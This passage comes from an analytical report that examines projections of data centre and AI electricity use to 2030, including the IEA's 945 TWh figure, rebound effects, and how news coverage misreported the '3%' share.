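The researchers may have mixed sources because Gartner's figure for 2025 was already available, while the IEA published its own only in April 2026, less than two months before the UNU report came out. But they should have said that the two figures came from different organisations, or started from the IEA's 415 TWh for 2024.

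### The case for borrowing, and its cost

Borrowing the projection was still sensible. Published estimates of data centres' present and future electricity use differ in some cases by a factor of 40, according to the IEA's *Understanding data centre electricity use in the AI era*, the announcement of a presentation on more than 100 studies and projections. A new model from a water and environment institute would have added one more estimate and needed much the same commercial data on servers. Using a well-known projection also makes the report's results easier to compare with other work.

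The IEA's modelling also gets more outside scrutiny than most. The reviewers whom Spencer and Singh thank in the 2026 update include Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres' electricity use since the 2000s, and George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, whose comparison of earlier estimates the IEA used in 2025. Employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also commented. The review is not fully independent, because the model's inputs include Koomey's papers and data from the Borderstep Institute in Germany, where another reviewer, Simon Hinterholzer, works.

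Because the UNU report borrowed its 2030 figure, readers could easily mistake it for the university's own finding and count one estimate as two. The executive summary introduces the 448 and 945 TWh with the sentence "The study reveals some striking numbers" and doesn't mention Gartner or the IEA. In the chapter on data centres, the only sign that the 2030 figure came from elsewhere is a superscript 56.

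Readers may also have seen the figure in coverage of the IEA's 2025 report, some of which had already confused data centres with AI. *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, an article on the solar industry news site PV Tech, correctly gave 945 TWh as the demand of all data centres, but later said that "AI data centres" would account for 3% of world consumption. Someone who remembered that claim in June 2026 could reasonably have thought that the United Nations had confirmed it.

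Independent confirmation would have to come from a different model. Gartner's figure of 980 TWh comes closer to this, but the IEA lists several of Gartner's older reports among its inputs, so the two are not completely independent. The IEA's statement that growth in 2025 was "in line with IEA projections" is only weak confirmation, because its 2025 figure is presumably also a modelled estimate. Meter readings from the companies would be a much better test.

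## Whether efficiency gains will lower AI's electricity use

The energy AI needs for each task is falling quickly, but Aczel and colleagues doubt that this will lower the 2030 figure, because greater efficiency encourages people to use AI more, which could cancel out the savings. Turnbull-McRae's article describes relying on efficiency as "a trap". AI's total electricity use is still rising, but it is unclear how much of the rise efficiency gains have caused. The IEA's 945 TWh figure already allows for both better efficiency and growing use.

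### When cheaper tasks raise the total

The argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his 1865 statement that "as a rule, new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption." More efficient engines made coal power cheaper, and people found new uses for it.

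Applied to AI, the argument has three premises: each task takes less energy, people therefore use AI more, and use grows faster than the energy per task falls. If all three are true, the total rises. The third is easy to overlook, but the conclusion depends on it, because:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

If the energy per task halves, AI's total electricity use rises only if the number of tasks more than doubles.

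Suppose a chatbot answers 1 billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, using 300 megawatt-hours a day. If its engineers halve the energy per query and the number of queries stays the same, it will use 150 megawatt-hours. If the lower cost attracts another 500 million queries a day, it will use 225 megawatt-hours, and half of the expected saving will be lost. Economists call this a partial rebound, here of 50%. The Jevons paradox occurs only when total use rises above its original level, as it would if the lower cost tripled the number of queries and the chatbot used 450 megawatt-hours.

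The number of queries might have grown anyway, for example because the chatbot got better or a company built it into a popular app. Suppose it would have reached 2.5 billion a day without the efficiency gain, and reached 3 billion with it. The chatbot still uses 450 megawatt-hours a day, but it would have used 750 without the gain. Efficiency has saved 300 megawatt-hours a day, and the rebound is only 20%. A rising total is therefore not enough to prove the paradox. One also has to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gain.

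Accounts of the paradox often blur these distinctions. Aczel and colleagues write that greater efficiency is "normally associated with an increase in overall consumption", although they say more cautiously in their executive summary that total impacts "may still rise". *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies Jevons's idea to the use of AI for evaluation and warns against treating the idea as a law, because the size of a rebound depends on how demand responds and what other costs remain.

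*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists an efficiency gain and elastic demand (demand that responds to price) as the two conditions for a direct rebound. For the full paradox, demand must respond more than proportionally. The price must also fall. Saving electricity alone would hardly lower the price of AI, because chips cost far more than the power they use, but most recent savings come from doing less computing per task, which frees up chips as well as electricity.

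### How fast energy per task is falling

According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. The best support for this claim is a study of Google's own data centres, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It measured the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini assistant, including ordinary processors and idle reserve machines, and added cooling and other overheads. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* (Mytton) attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and another 1.4-fold to better use of the hardware.

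Google's result may not be typical, though. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours means the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, more than twice the 2.9 that Alex de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT in 2023, so Google seems to have started from an unusually inefficient position. Longer-term trends are also slower than tenfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, and the best AI chips do 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the energy per task by a factor of just under four a year, before any savings from running the models more efficiently.

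Some of the apparent progress comes from better measurement. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, compare two measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which processes many requests at once as commercial services do, gave 0.04 watt-hours per query. The AI Energy Score, which processes requests one at a time, gave 1.72, about 40 times as much. Comparing an old one-at-a-time figure with a new batched one would therefore show a large improvement even if nothing had changed. Oviedo and colleagues consider the 2.9 watt-hours for ChatGPT outdated for this reason, so only part of the drop from that figure to OpenAI's 0.34 reflects greater efficiency.

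Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, used simulation to estimate the energy per query. They took the published speeds of several large models on a standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and divided the server's power by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) produced per second to get the energy per token. They multiplied this by the length of the answer, added the energy for cooling, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different answer lengths and power levels. For models with over 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 watt-hours, and half of all queries used between 0.16 and 0.60.

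| Task | Watt-hours | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Measured in Google's data centres by Elsworth and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B, answer of about 370 tokens | 0.21 | Measured by ML.ENERGY, graphics processors only |
| Large model, typical answer of 300 tokens | 0.31 | Simulated by Oviedo and colleagues |
| Large model, long answer of 5,000 tokens | 3.91 | Simulated by Oviedo and colleagues |
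| DeepSeek-R1, answer of about 11,300 tokens | 7.45 | Measured by ML.ENERGY on newer chips, graphics processors only |

They expect a further 8- to 20-fold reduction from methods that companies already use or will soon adopt. In their cautious example, better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, better scheduling a factor of 2, and smaller or better-designed models a factor of 2.5, which multiply to about 8. The first premise is therefore sound, even if energy per task falls more slowly than tenfold a year.

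### More users and heavier tasks

There are no complete statistics on how much people use AI. The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled over the past year and their revenue grew fivefold, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and the tasks stayed the same, the number of tasks would have had to grow fifteenfold, or fivefold per user, to explain that rise. Some people probably use AI that much more, but a growing share of the electricity must also go to training or to heavier tasks.

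Spencer and Singh calculate that the electricity used by data centres today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. They infer from the scale of companies' investment that agents and other new uses must be growing fast. But if companies are building more than they need, the new uses may never grow enough to fill that capacity.

Among the heavier uses of AI, reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, are the best documented. In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a long answer uses about 13 times as much energy as a typical one. Serving a billion typical queries a day takes 0.73 gigawatt-hours, including spare capacity and networking. If a tenth of the queries need long answers, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The researchers chose a tenth because long answers would then make up roughly half of all tokens, in line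 with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Such a change would hardly affect a median like Google's, because the heaviest tenth of prompts could use far more electricity without changing the middle value. Even for typical queries, the 0.73 gigawatt-hours averages about 0.56 watt-hours each once spare capacity and networking are excluded, nearly twice the median of 0.31. Multiplying a median by the number of prompts therefore underestimates total electricity use.

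Agents could raise the average much further. If one request in a hundred went to an agent using 50 watt-hours per task, Spencer and Singh's figure, and the rest used 0.3 watt-hours each, the average would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 watt-hours. But the 50 watt-hour figure is derived from the AI Energy Score, which tends to overestimate what commercial services use. If the true figure were 5, the same shift would raise the average only to about 0.35. Agents can also work while nobody is waiting, so people's screen time does not limit how many tasks agents do.

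Video takes even more energy per task, but its total is less certain. According to the UNU report, a clip can use from 0.14 to more than 400 watt-hours, depending on the model, length and resolution. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that Google's median doesn't cover video or images. In the UNU report's more demanding scenario, video uses 1.4 TWh a year, or 0.15% of the 945 TWh for all data centres. With the same mix of clips, people would have to make about 170 million a day, instead of the scenario's 25 million, for video to reach 1%.

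### Whether cheaper AI caused the growth

The second premise, that people use AI more because each task takes less energy, is the hardest to test. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, Facebook's owner, Meta, found in 2022 that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because these gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". Meta's engineers could observe this directly, but the finding covers only one company and predates ChatGPT.

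AI answers in web search are probably another example. Adding them to all 5 trillion yearly searches would take 40 TWh at 8 watt-hours each, which is more than Google's entire electricity use, but 1.2 TWh at 0.24 watt-hours each. Google could hardly have offered them widely at the higher figure, so this use probably exists only because the energy per answer fell. Most people who see the answers don't pay for them, so the lower cost affects what Google offers more than what users choose.

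The growth in providers' revenue also fits the argument. If revenue rises while prices fall, purchases must have grown by a larger factor than prices have fallen, as they would if demand were elastic enough for the full paradox. But AI also improved a great deal over the same period, and some of the growth probably came from people wanting more of it for that reason, and would have happened at the old prices.

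*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) calls an overall increase "highly plausible" and argues that it depends on business incentives as well as technology. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Data Centres and Energy* describes one such incentive. A company that makes AI search more efficient would probably use the freed capacity to serve more requests and earn more. If it keeps the same servers just as busy, its electricity use stays roughly the same, which is a rebound of about 100%. For a larger rebound, it has to buy more servers, which the current shortage of memory chips makes difficult.

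A substantial rebound therefore seems likely. Whether it exceeds 100%, as the Jevons paradox requires, is not known.

### The plateau of the 2010s

For a long period, efficiency gains did contain data centres' electricity demand. Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that data centres' computing output had grown several-fold over the 2010s while their electricity use had barely risen. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that the workload grew by 340% from 2015 to 2022, while electricity use grew by 20 to 70%. The electricity needed for each unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73%. Cheaper computing may well have encouraged some of the extra use, but not nearly enough to cancel the savings.

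Past forecasts that underestimated efficiency gains were far too high. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 warning that the internet could use half of the US electricity supply by 2010, when data centres' share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centres' electricity use in 2030 at 8,000 TWh, more than eight times the IEA's current projection for that year.

Much of the saving came from companies moving their computing from their own server rooms to hyperscale data centres. Based on the utilisation and cooling figures in the IEA's model, the same work takes about a third of the electricity there. But a company can make this move only once. Google's data centres now use only about 10% more electricity than the computing equipment inside them, so even perfect cooling and power supply would save only about 9%.

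The plateau ended as these savings became harder to find and companies began buying large numbers of high-power AI servers. Data centres' electricity use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024. In 2025 it grew by 17%, while world electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this history. Oviedo and colleagues think AI is repeating the old pattern, in which total use grows but efficiency keeps the growth moderate. Luccioni and colleagues accept that past warnings proved wrong, partly because of poor data and flawed methods, but reply that AI need not follow the same pattern. They also quote a 2022 prediction by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models "will plateau, then shrink". Patterson also co-wrote the Google study.

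*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* goes further, arguing that hardware and data-centre efficiency are approaching physical limits, after which energy use will follow demand more closely. This is convincing for cooling but less so for AI models, which have recently become much more efficient and where further savings look achievable. The plateau in data-centre electricity use in the 2010s shows that efficiency gains do not "normally" raise the total, contrary to the UNU report. But with electricity use in AI-focused data centres growing by 50% a year, another plateau is unlikely to begin soon.

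### Efficiency gains already in the 945 TWh

The rebound argument is no reason to raise the 945 TWh figure, because the server forecasts behind it already include a guess at how much use will grow as AI gets cheaper. Adding a rebound would count that growth twice. Aczel and colleagues don't add one, but Turnbull-McRae's article introduces the 3% figure immediately after describing efficiency as a trap, so readers could easily think that the figure leaves out efficiency gains or that the rebound will push it higher.

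The fall in energy per query also does not justify lowering the projection by the same proportion, because the IEA counts servers rather than queries. The IEA explores faster efficiency gains in a separate case. Its base case for 2030 hardly changed between April 2025 and April 2026, although Google announced its 33-fold reduction in energy per query during that time.

The figure could still be too low if falling costs raise demand more than the forecasters expected. Server sales above the forecast would be evidence of this.

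### Limits on use and low-energy settings

To prevent a rebound, Aczel and colleagues recommend that organisations set "resource budgets", which limit the tokens, hours of chip time or kilowatt-hours they use for AI. Budgets have an advantage over efficiency measures because they directly limit the number of tasks. Aczel and colleagues also want developers to choose lighter default settings, such as lower resolution and shorter clips for video.

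A limit on tokens is a crude way to save energy, however. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a typical query uses about four times as much electricity on the largest Llama 3.1 model as on the 70-billion-parameter version, for the same number of tokens. A limit in kilowatt-hours would avoid this problem, but customers could apply it only if providers told them how much electricity each task used. Limits within each organisation also don't restrict the number of organisations that use AI.

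Another objection to limiting tokens is that it stops people from doing useful things. Masley, in *Jevons’ Paradox*, criticises treating the paradox as purely negative. If people use more AI because it has become cheaper, they presumably get something out of it, and a limit restricts valuable and trivial uses alike. Oviedo and colleagues prefer routing, in which software sends each request to the smallest model that can handle it. In studies they cite, routing kept 97% of the quality of the answers at a quarter to half of the cost. But routing is itself an efficiency gain, so it could also lead to more use.

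Increased use could also offset the savings from low-resolution video, although they are so large that a full rebound is hard to imagine. The energy needed for a clip grows with the square of both the number of pixels and the number of frames. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels and cuts the energy by about 94%. Halving the number of frames as well brings the saving to about 98%. People would have to make 16 times as many clips to cancel the first saving and 64 times as many to cancel both. The pictures would be blurrier and the motion less natural, and some users would make a second version at full quality, using more energy than if they had made only that one. Even if the smaller picture size cut the energy used for every clip in the UNU report's video scenario by 94%, it would save only about 1.3 TWh a year.

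Users' savings also lower total electricity use only if providers don't fill the freed capacity with other work, so voluntary restraint may achieve little. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons paradox makes regulating AI sustainability imperative* argues for binding law on these grounds, and notes that the coalition of countries and 37 AI companies formed at the Paris AI summit made only voluntary commitments. A legal limit on a data centre's total electricity use would apply however little electricity each task needed. It would also be much stricter than the disclosure rules and internal budgets that the UNU report recommends, and companies could respond by building in countries without one.

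## Central estimate or upper limit: the range and the 2030 horizon

The 945 TWh figure is the IEA's central estimate for 2030, so "up to 3%" wrongly presents it as an upper limit. In the IEA's highest case, data centres use about 1,250 TWh in 2030, or 3.7% of the world's electricity. In its lowest, they use about 700 TWh, or 2.1%. By April 2026 the IEA had barely changed its central estimate, but it considered the highest outcomes for 2030 less likely than it had a year earlier.

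### Forecasts, projections and ceilings

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, while a projection shows what would happen under certain assumptions, such as companies buying as many servers as market analysts predict. The central case is the projection whose assumptions the modellers consider most balanced. A ceiling is a level they think the real figure won't exceed.

The IEA's yearly World Energy Outlook presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). The base case for data centres is closer to a forecast, because it relies on forecasts of server sales. Spencer and Singh call it "a balanced assessment" of AI's momentum and the obstacles to growth. But they give no probability for it, so readers can't tell from their work how likely data centres are to use more than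 945 TWh.

### The sensitivity cases

The IEA also ran its model with three other sets of assumptions. In the Lift-Off Case, people and companies adopt AI faster, supply chains hold up better, and developers are more flexible about where they build data centres and how they power them. Data centres use over 1,700 TWh in 2035, around 45% more than in the base case.

The High Efficiency Case keeps demand for AI and other digital services the same as in the base case but assumes faster progress in software, hardware and buildings. Spencer and Singh's examples include using smaller models suited to the task and moving some computing out of large data centres and closer to users. Together, the efficiency gains cut electricity use by more than 15%. Because demand stays the same, the case leaves out any rebound effect.

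In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly than expected, companies struggle to make money from it, and local obstacles and tight supply chains delay construction. Electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030. People still use more digital services every year, but more efficient equipment offsets most of the increase.

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | Share of world electricity in 2030 | 2035 (TWh) | Share of world electricity in 2035 |
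|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | about 1,250 | 3.7% | over 1,700 | 4.4% |
| Base | 945 | just under 3% | about 1,200 | just over 3% |
| High Efficiency | about 800 | 2.4% | 970 | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | about 700 | 2.1% | about 700 | under 2% |

The 2030 figures for the three sensitivity cases are estimates based on the IEA's descriptions. Spencer and Singh write that use triples by 2030 in the Lift-Off Case, which gives 1,245 TWh when applied to the 2024 figure of 415 TWh. The High Efficiency figure is 15% below the base case, and the Headwinds figure assumes that use has already plateaued. Each case's share is its figure divided by the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

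The base case is close to the middle of this range. The midpoint between the highest and lowest cases is about 970 TWh in 2030 and 1,200 TWh in 2035.

Data centres' electricity use could exceed even the Lift-Off Case. In the base case, it grows by about 15% a year until 2030, then by 5% a year until 2035. In the Lift-Off Case, growth after 2030 is about 6% a year. If the base case's 15% growth continued until 2035, use would reach about 1,900 TWh, well above the Lift-Off Case. Spencer and Singh think an even higher case may be possible after 2030.

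The cases also change several things at once, so they don't show how much each assumption matters. They don't cover every plausible combination either. If AI grew as in the Lift-Off Case and efficiency improved as in the High Efficiency Case, data centres would use roughly 1,060 TWh in 2030, not far above the base case.

### "Could", "could exceed" and "up to"

Data centres "could" use any of the amounts in the table, so the word doesn't show which is most likely. The UNU report's statement that use "could exceed" 945 TWh is also true, because that figure is a central estimate, but it leaves out that use could also be lower. By June 2026, when the UNU report came out, the IEA had already written that bottlenecks were "reducing the likelihood of more aggressive near-term scenarios".

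"Up to 3%" is wrong as an upper limit for data centres. Three per cent of 33,600 TWh is 1,008 TWh, which data centres would exceed if their use came out just 6% above the IEA's latest central figure of 950 TWh.

The Live Science headline is easier to defend if read literally, as a claim about AI alone. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030. If all of the extra 300 TWh or so in the Lift-Off Case also went to AI, its total would be about 760 TWh, a little over 2% of the world's electricity. AI will therefore probably use less than 3% in 2030, but the UNU report didn't estimate a maximum for AI. The headline is plausible only because its two errors have opposite effects. It attributes all data centres' electricity to AI, which overstates AI's use, and it treats a central estimate as a maximum, which understates the upper limit.

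Other writers have made the second error too. *Digital Transformation*, Khattak's article for an oil and gas news site, puts data centres' possible use "as high as 1,200 TWh by 2035 in the base case", although the IEA's highest case is 500 TWh above that. PV Tech reserved "up to" for the top of the range, 4.4% in 2035, but presented this as a 45% increase on the 3% for 2030. The 45% is the gap between the Lift-Off Case and the base case in 2035. The mistake is hard to spot because increasing 3% by 45% also gives about 4.4%. IEA staff used the clearest wording in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, where they wrote "we project" that use will more than double to "around" 945 TWh.

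### Why 2030

The server forecasts behind the IEA's projection cover only about five years. By 2035, companies will have replaced most of today's servers, with purchases made in years the forecasts don't cover. This is one reason the projection's range widens from about 550 TWh in 2030 to 1,000 TWh in 2035.

The energy industry can't plan on such a short horizon. A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but power lines and power stations often take much longer. Spencer and Singh report that new transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines around five, and that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. A power company that ordered a gas turbine today might not receive it until late 2031, so most of the turbines that will power data centres in 2030 must already be on order.

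Chips leave more room for change. Companies could still decide in 2027 or 2028 to build a data centre that opens by 2030, and fill it with chips that nobody has ordered yet. However, analysts whom Spencer and Singh cite estimate that the memory shortage will limit new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year until the end of 2027, roughly the rate at which companies add capacity in the base case. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so one begun now would not add to supply before late 2028.

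These limits make the original Lift-Off figure for 2030 look hard to reach. At the IEA's average rates of equipment use and cooling, each gigawatt of servers uses about 5.4 TWh a year, so an extra 300 TWh would require around 55 gigawatts. If the memory supply allows little extra capacity before 2028, companies would have to install nearly all of it in three years. That would mean adding about 18 gigawatts a year on top of the 20 gigawatts of AI servers they are adding annually by 2030 in the base case. They would need less new capacity if the new servers were busier than average or old ones were kept running longer, but they would still have to expand much faster than the base case assumes.

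After 2030, most of these constraints should ease as manufacturers open new factories and grid operators finish new lines. Growth will then depend more on how useful AI becomes and whether people pay for it, which nobody can predict from manufacturers' existing orders.

### Two revisions in 2026

In April 2026, the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, still around 3% of the world's electricity. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, takes the increase in the 2030 projection from 945 to 950 TWh as a sign that demand for AI "remain[s] strong". An increase of half a per cent is too small to show this. Spencer and Singh explain that rising investment and more planned projects would seem to justify a higher figure, but physical and financial obstacles offset them.

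The IEA changed the other cases more. Lift-Off is now closer to the base case in the near term, while High Efficiency and Headwinds diverge from the base case somewhat later than before, because investment is strong and people are taking up energy-intensive uses such as AI agents. The range for the next few years has therefore narrowed from both sides, and the 1,250 TWh in the table is probably higher than the IEA would now project for 2030.

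The new estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 is only 2% higher than the roughly 476 TWh implied by the IEA's original projection, assuming steady growth. To rise from the new 2025 estimate to 950 TWh by 2030, use has to grow by 14.4% a year, slightly less than the 14.7% in the original projection.

Reaching 950 TWh would still mean slower growth than in 2025. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and at that rate it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, or 3.2% of the world's electricity. Reaching only 700 TWh, as in the Headwinds Case, would mean average growth of less than 8% a year from 2025.

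The 2025 projection relied on server data from IDC, while the 2026 charts cite Omdia, another market research company. The change of supplier makes the stability of the central figure slightly more reassuring, but it is not an independent check, because the IEA used the same basic method both times and both companies study the same manufacturers.

The next World Energy Outlook, which includes the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, published by Carbon Brief, that its main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the energy shock from the Strait of Hormuz crisis. This is only weak evidence that the 950 TWh figure still holds, because the IEA could raise or lower its data-centre figure by a third without much effect on the scenarios as a whole. According to Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, electricity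 makes up about 20% of the energy the world's consumers use, so data centres' 3% of electricity would be only about 0.6% of that energy.

The main scenarios also deal with a different kind of uncertainty from the data-centre cases, which vary how fast people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and how quickly companies can build. Two of the main scenarios differ in which government policies they include, and the third works backwards from a climate target.

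### How much the investment boom changes

Global investment in data centres reached $500 billion in 2024, according to RiEnergia, and was heading for $580 billion in 2025, according to Down To Earth. For 2026, the leading cloud and AI infrastructure companies announced capital spending of $715 billion, mostly on data centres. That is 75% more than the year before, and more than the US energy sector invested in 2024.

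But the base case already assumes spending on this scale. Spencer and Singh calculate that it requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The $715 billion doesn't cover every company that builds data centres, so total investment in 2026 may well be above this average. Investment would have to stay above the average for several years to be good evidence that the 950 TWh estimate is too low.

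Money also buys less data centre capacity than it used to. An advanced AI data centre can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the servers. At that price, $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 gigawatts. That is less than in the base case, where companies add 20 gigawatts of AI servers each year by the end of the decade. Some of the extra spending covers higher prices for the same equipment, especially memory.

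The boom may also not last. The big companies used to pay for data centres largely out of their income, but in 2026 the spending will absorb nearly all the cash their businesses generate. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025. By February 2026, shares in the newer, smaller cloud companies had lost almost all of their gains since March 2025, as investors worried that spending was running ahead of revenue. If lenders lost confidence, companies could cut their orders for 2028 and later, and fewer servers would be running in 2030. The total could therefore fall below the central projection, although shortages prevent it from going far above.

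Government support makes such a fall less likely. At least 37 US states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. China also supports the industry, but senior officials there have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

### Shortages of power and local opposition

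A data centre needs a site, chips, cooling equipment and electricity, and the scarcest of these limits how quickly it can be built. Spending more on chips doesn't help if the building has no power. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for other buyers. The conflict in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Qatar used to produce about a third of the world's helium, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. They have been drawing on stocks and other suppliers, so the effect on server production by 2030 is hard to estimate.

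Long queues for grid connections can greatly overstate future demand. In Texas, the queue for large users of electricity, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. If three-quarters of the queue is still data centres, as it was in 2024, they would need about as much power as all the computing equipment the IEA expects in data centres worldwide in 2030. Most of these projects will clearly not open by then.

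Some American developers are avoiding the queue by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. Spencer and Singh expect such plants to have a capacity of 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. But to supply a data centre reliably, a developer has to install 30 to 70% more capacity than the site needs, so these plants could serve only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. That is less than a tenth of what the world's data centres would need. The developers also have to wait for the same scarce turbines, and only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building.

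Local opposition has become another obstacle. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres that voters in ten states decided on 3 November 2026. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one.

Construction has nevertheless continued. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* links to the company's count of $160 billion worth of US data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026, amid efforts to halt or ban them. A town can keep a data centre out, but the developer can usually look for another site, so refusals reduce the world's electricity use by less than their number suggests. They can still lower it for a time, because a project that moves may have to join a new queue for a grid connection. With waits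 of five years or more, a data centre that loses its site in 2026 might not open until after 2030.

Together, these obstacles make a total near 1,250 TWh in 2030 unlikely, but the share could still pass 3%. Gartner's June 2026 figures imply that data centres' electricity use is growing by 26% in 2026. If the IEA's estimate for 2025 grew by 26% in 2026, average growth of about 13% a year from 2027 would take it past 1,008 TWh in 2030.

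## What 3% of world electricity amounts to

The 945 TWh projected for data centres in 2030 is just under 3% of the roughly 33,600 TWh of electricity that the IEA expects the world to use that year. The 945 TWh is a much smaller share of the world's total energy use, but a large share of the electricity used in the few places where data centres cluster. Aczel and colleagues convert it into carbon, water and land. They assume the world will generate electricity in 2030 the same way it does now. The water figure is for generating the electricity, though some news reports mistook it for cooling water.

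### Electricity, energy and the choice of total

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (July 2026) put world electricity consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecast 30,700 TWh for 2027. On those figures, 945 TWh is 3.3% of the 2025 total and 3.1% of the 2027 total. It would be less than 3% only if world consumption exceeded 31,500 TWh, which would happen in 2028 if demand kept growing by at least 3% a year.

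The 2030 total is also a projection, and it may be somewhat low. To reach 33,600 TWh, world demand has to grow by about 3.1% a year after 2027, but the IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If growth continued at 3.8%, the total would be about 34,300 TWh, and 945 TWh would be 2.8% of it, practically the same share as before. Errors in the world total therefore affect the 3% figure far less than errors in the figure for data centres.

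It also matters whether a total refers to generation or consumption. Consumption is lower, because power stations use some of the electricity they generate and the grid loses more on the way. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, and power stations generated 460 TWh, or 11% more, to supply it. Data centres' share in 2030 comes out at about 3% whether both numbers are for generation or both are for consumption. Dividing data centres' consumption by the world's generation would give only about 2.5%, if grids lose a similar proportion everywhere.

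Confusing electricity with energy causes a much bigger error. *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, a report from the news agency AFP that The Star published in April 2025, stated that data centres would consume "about three percent of global energy by 2030". Most of the energy people use is fuel burned directly in engines, boilers and furnaces, so data centres' share of energy would be about 0.6%. Counting the heat that power stations waste would raise that share, but it would still be well below 3%. Taken literally, AFP's sentence means that data centres would use about 5,000 TWh, or 15% of the world's electricity. A few paragraphs earlier, the article uses the right unit, giving data centres 1.5% of global electricity in 2024.

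### Data centres' part in the growth of demand

The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will grow by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030. World demand will grow by about 5,800 TWh over the same period, so data centres account for 9% of the increase. The IEA says less than 10%. Light industry adds the most, followed by electric vehicles, household appliances and air conditioning. Data centres come fifth, ahead of heating and of heavy industries such as steel and cement.

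An earlier projection gives much the same result. *Data centre electricity demand growth* (D'Ambrosio, 2024), a set of IEA slides from five months before the 945 TWh figure came out, projects that world electricity demand will rise by 6,760 TWh between 2023 and 2030. Data centres' growth from 361 to 945 TWh over those years would be just under 9% of that increase.

Data centres are projected to account for a larger share of the growth in world electricity demand than they used to. Between 2014 and 2024 they accounted for about 4% of the growth, or 250 TWh, while air conditioning added 700 TWh. Even if data centres used no more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, world demand would still grow by about 3.0% a year instead of 3.2%.

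Electricity supply is growing quickly too. The IEA expects global solar output to rise by around 600 TWh in 2026, which is more than the projected growth in data centres' demand over six years. Solar power won't necessarily meet that demand, because every other growing use needs part of the same 600 TWh and data centres also run at night.

### Comparisons with countries

Aczel and colleagues used data from Ember, an energy think tank, to rank data centres among countries by electricity use. They placed data centres eleventh for 2025, between France (468 TWh) and Saudi Arabia (422 TWh). Turnbull-McRae wrote that data centres used as much electricity as Saudi Arabia, "the world's 11th largest electricity consumer". Both statements are correct, because Saudi Arabia is eleventh among countries and would drop to twelfth if data centres were included.

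The ranking for 2030 is less certain. Aczel and colleagues rank 945 TWh sixth, but the IEA described the same amount as slightly more than Japan uses, and Japan is the fifth-largest consumer. Ember's national totals probably include electricity lost in the grid, which would make its figure for Japan higher than the IEA's. The 945 TWh excludes these losses. Adding them would raise the data-centre totals to about 1,050 TWh in 2030 and about 500 TWh in 2025, which is more than France's total.

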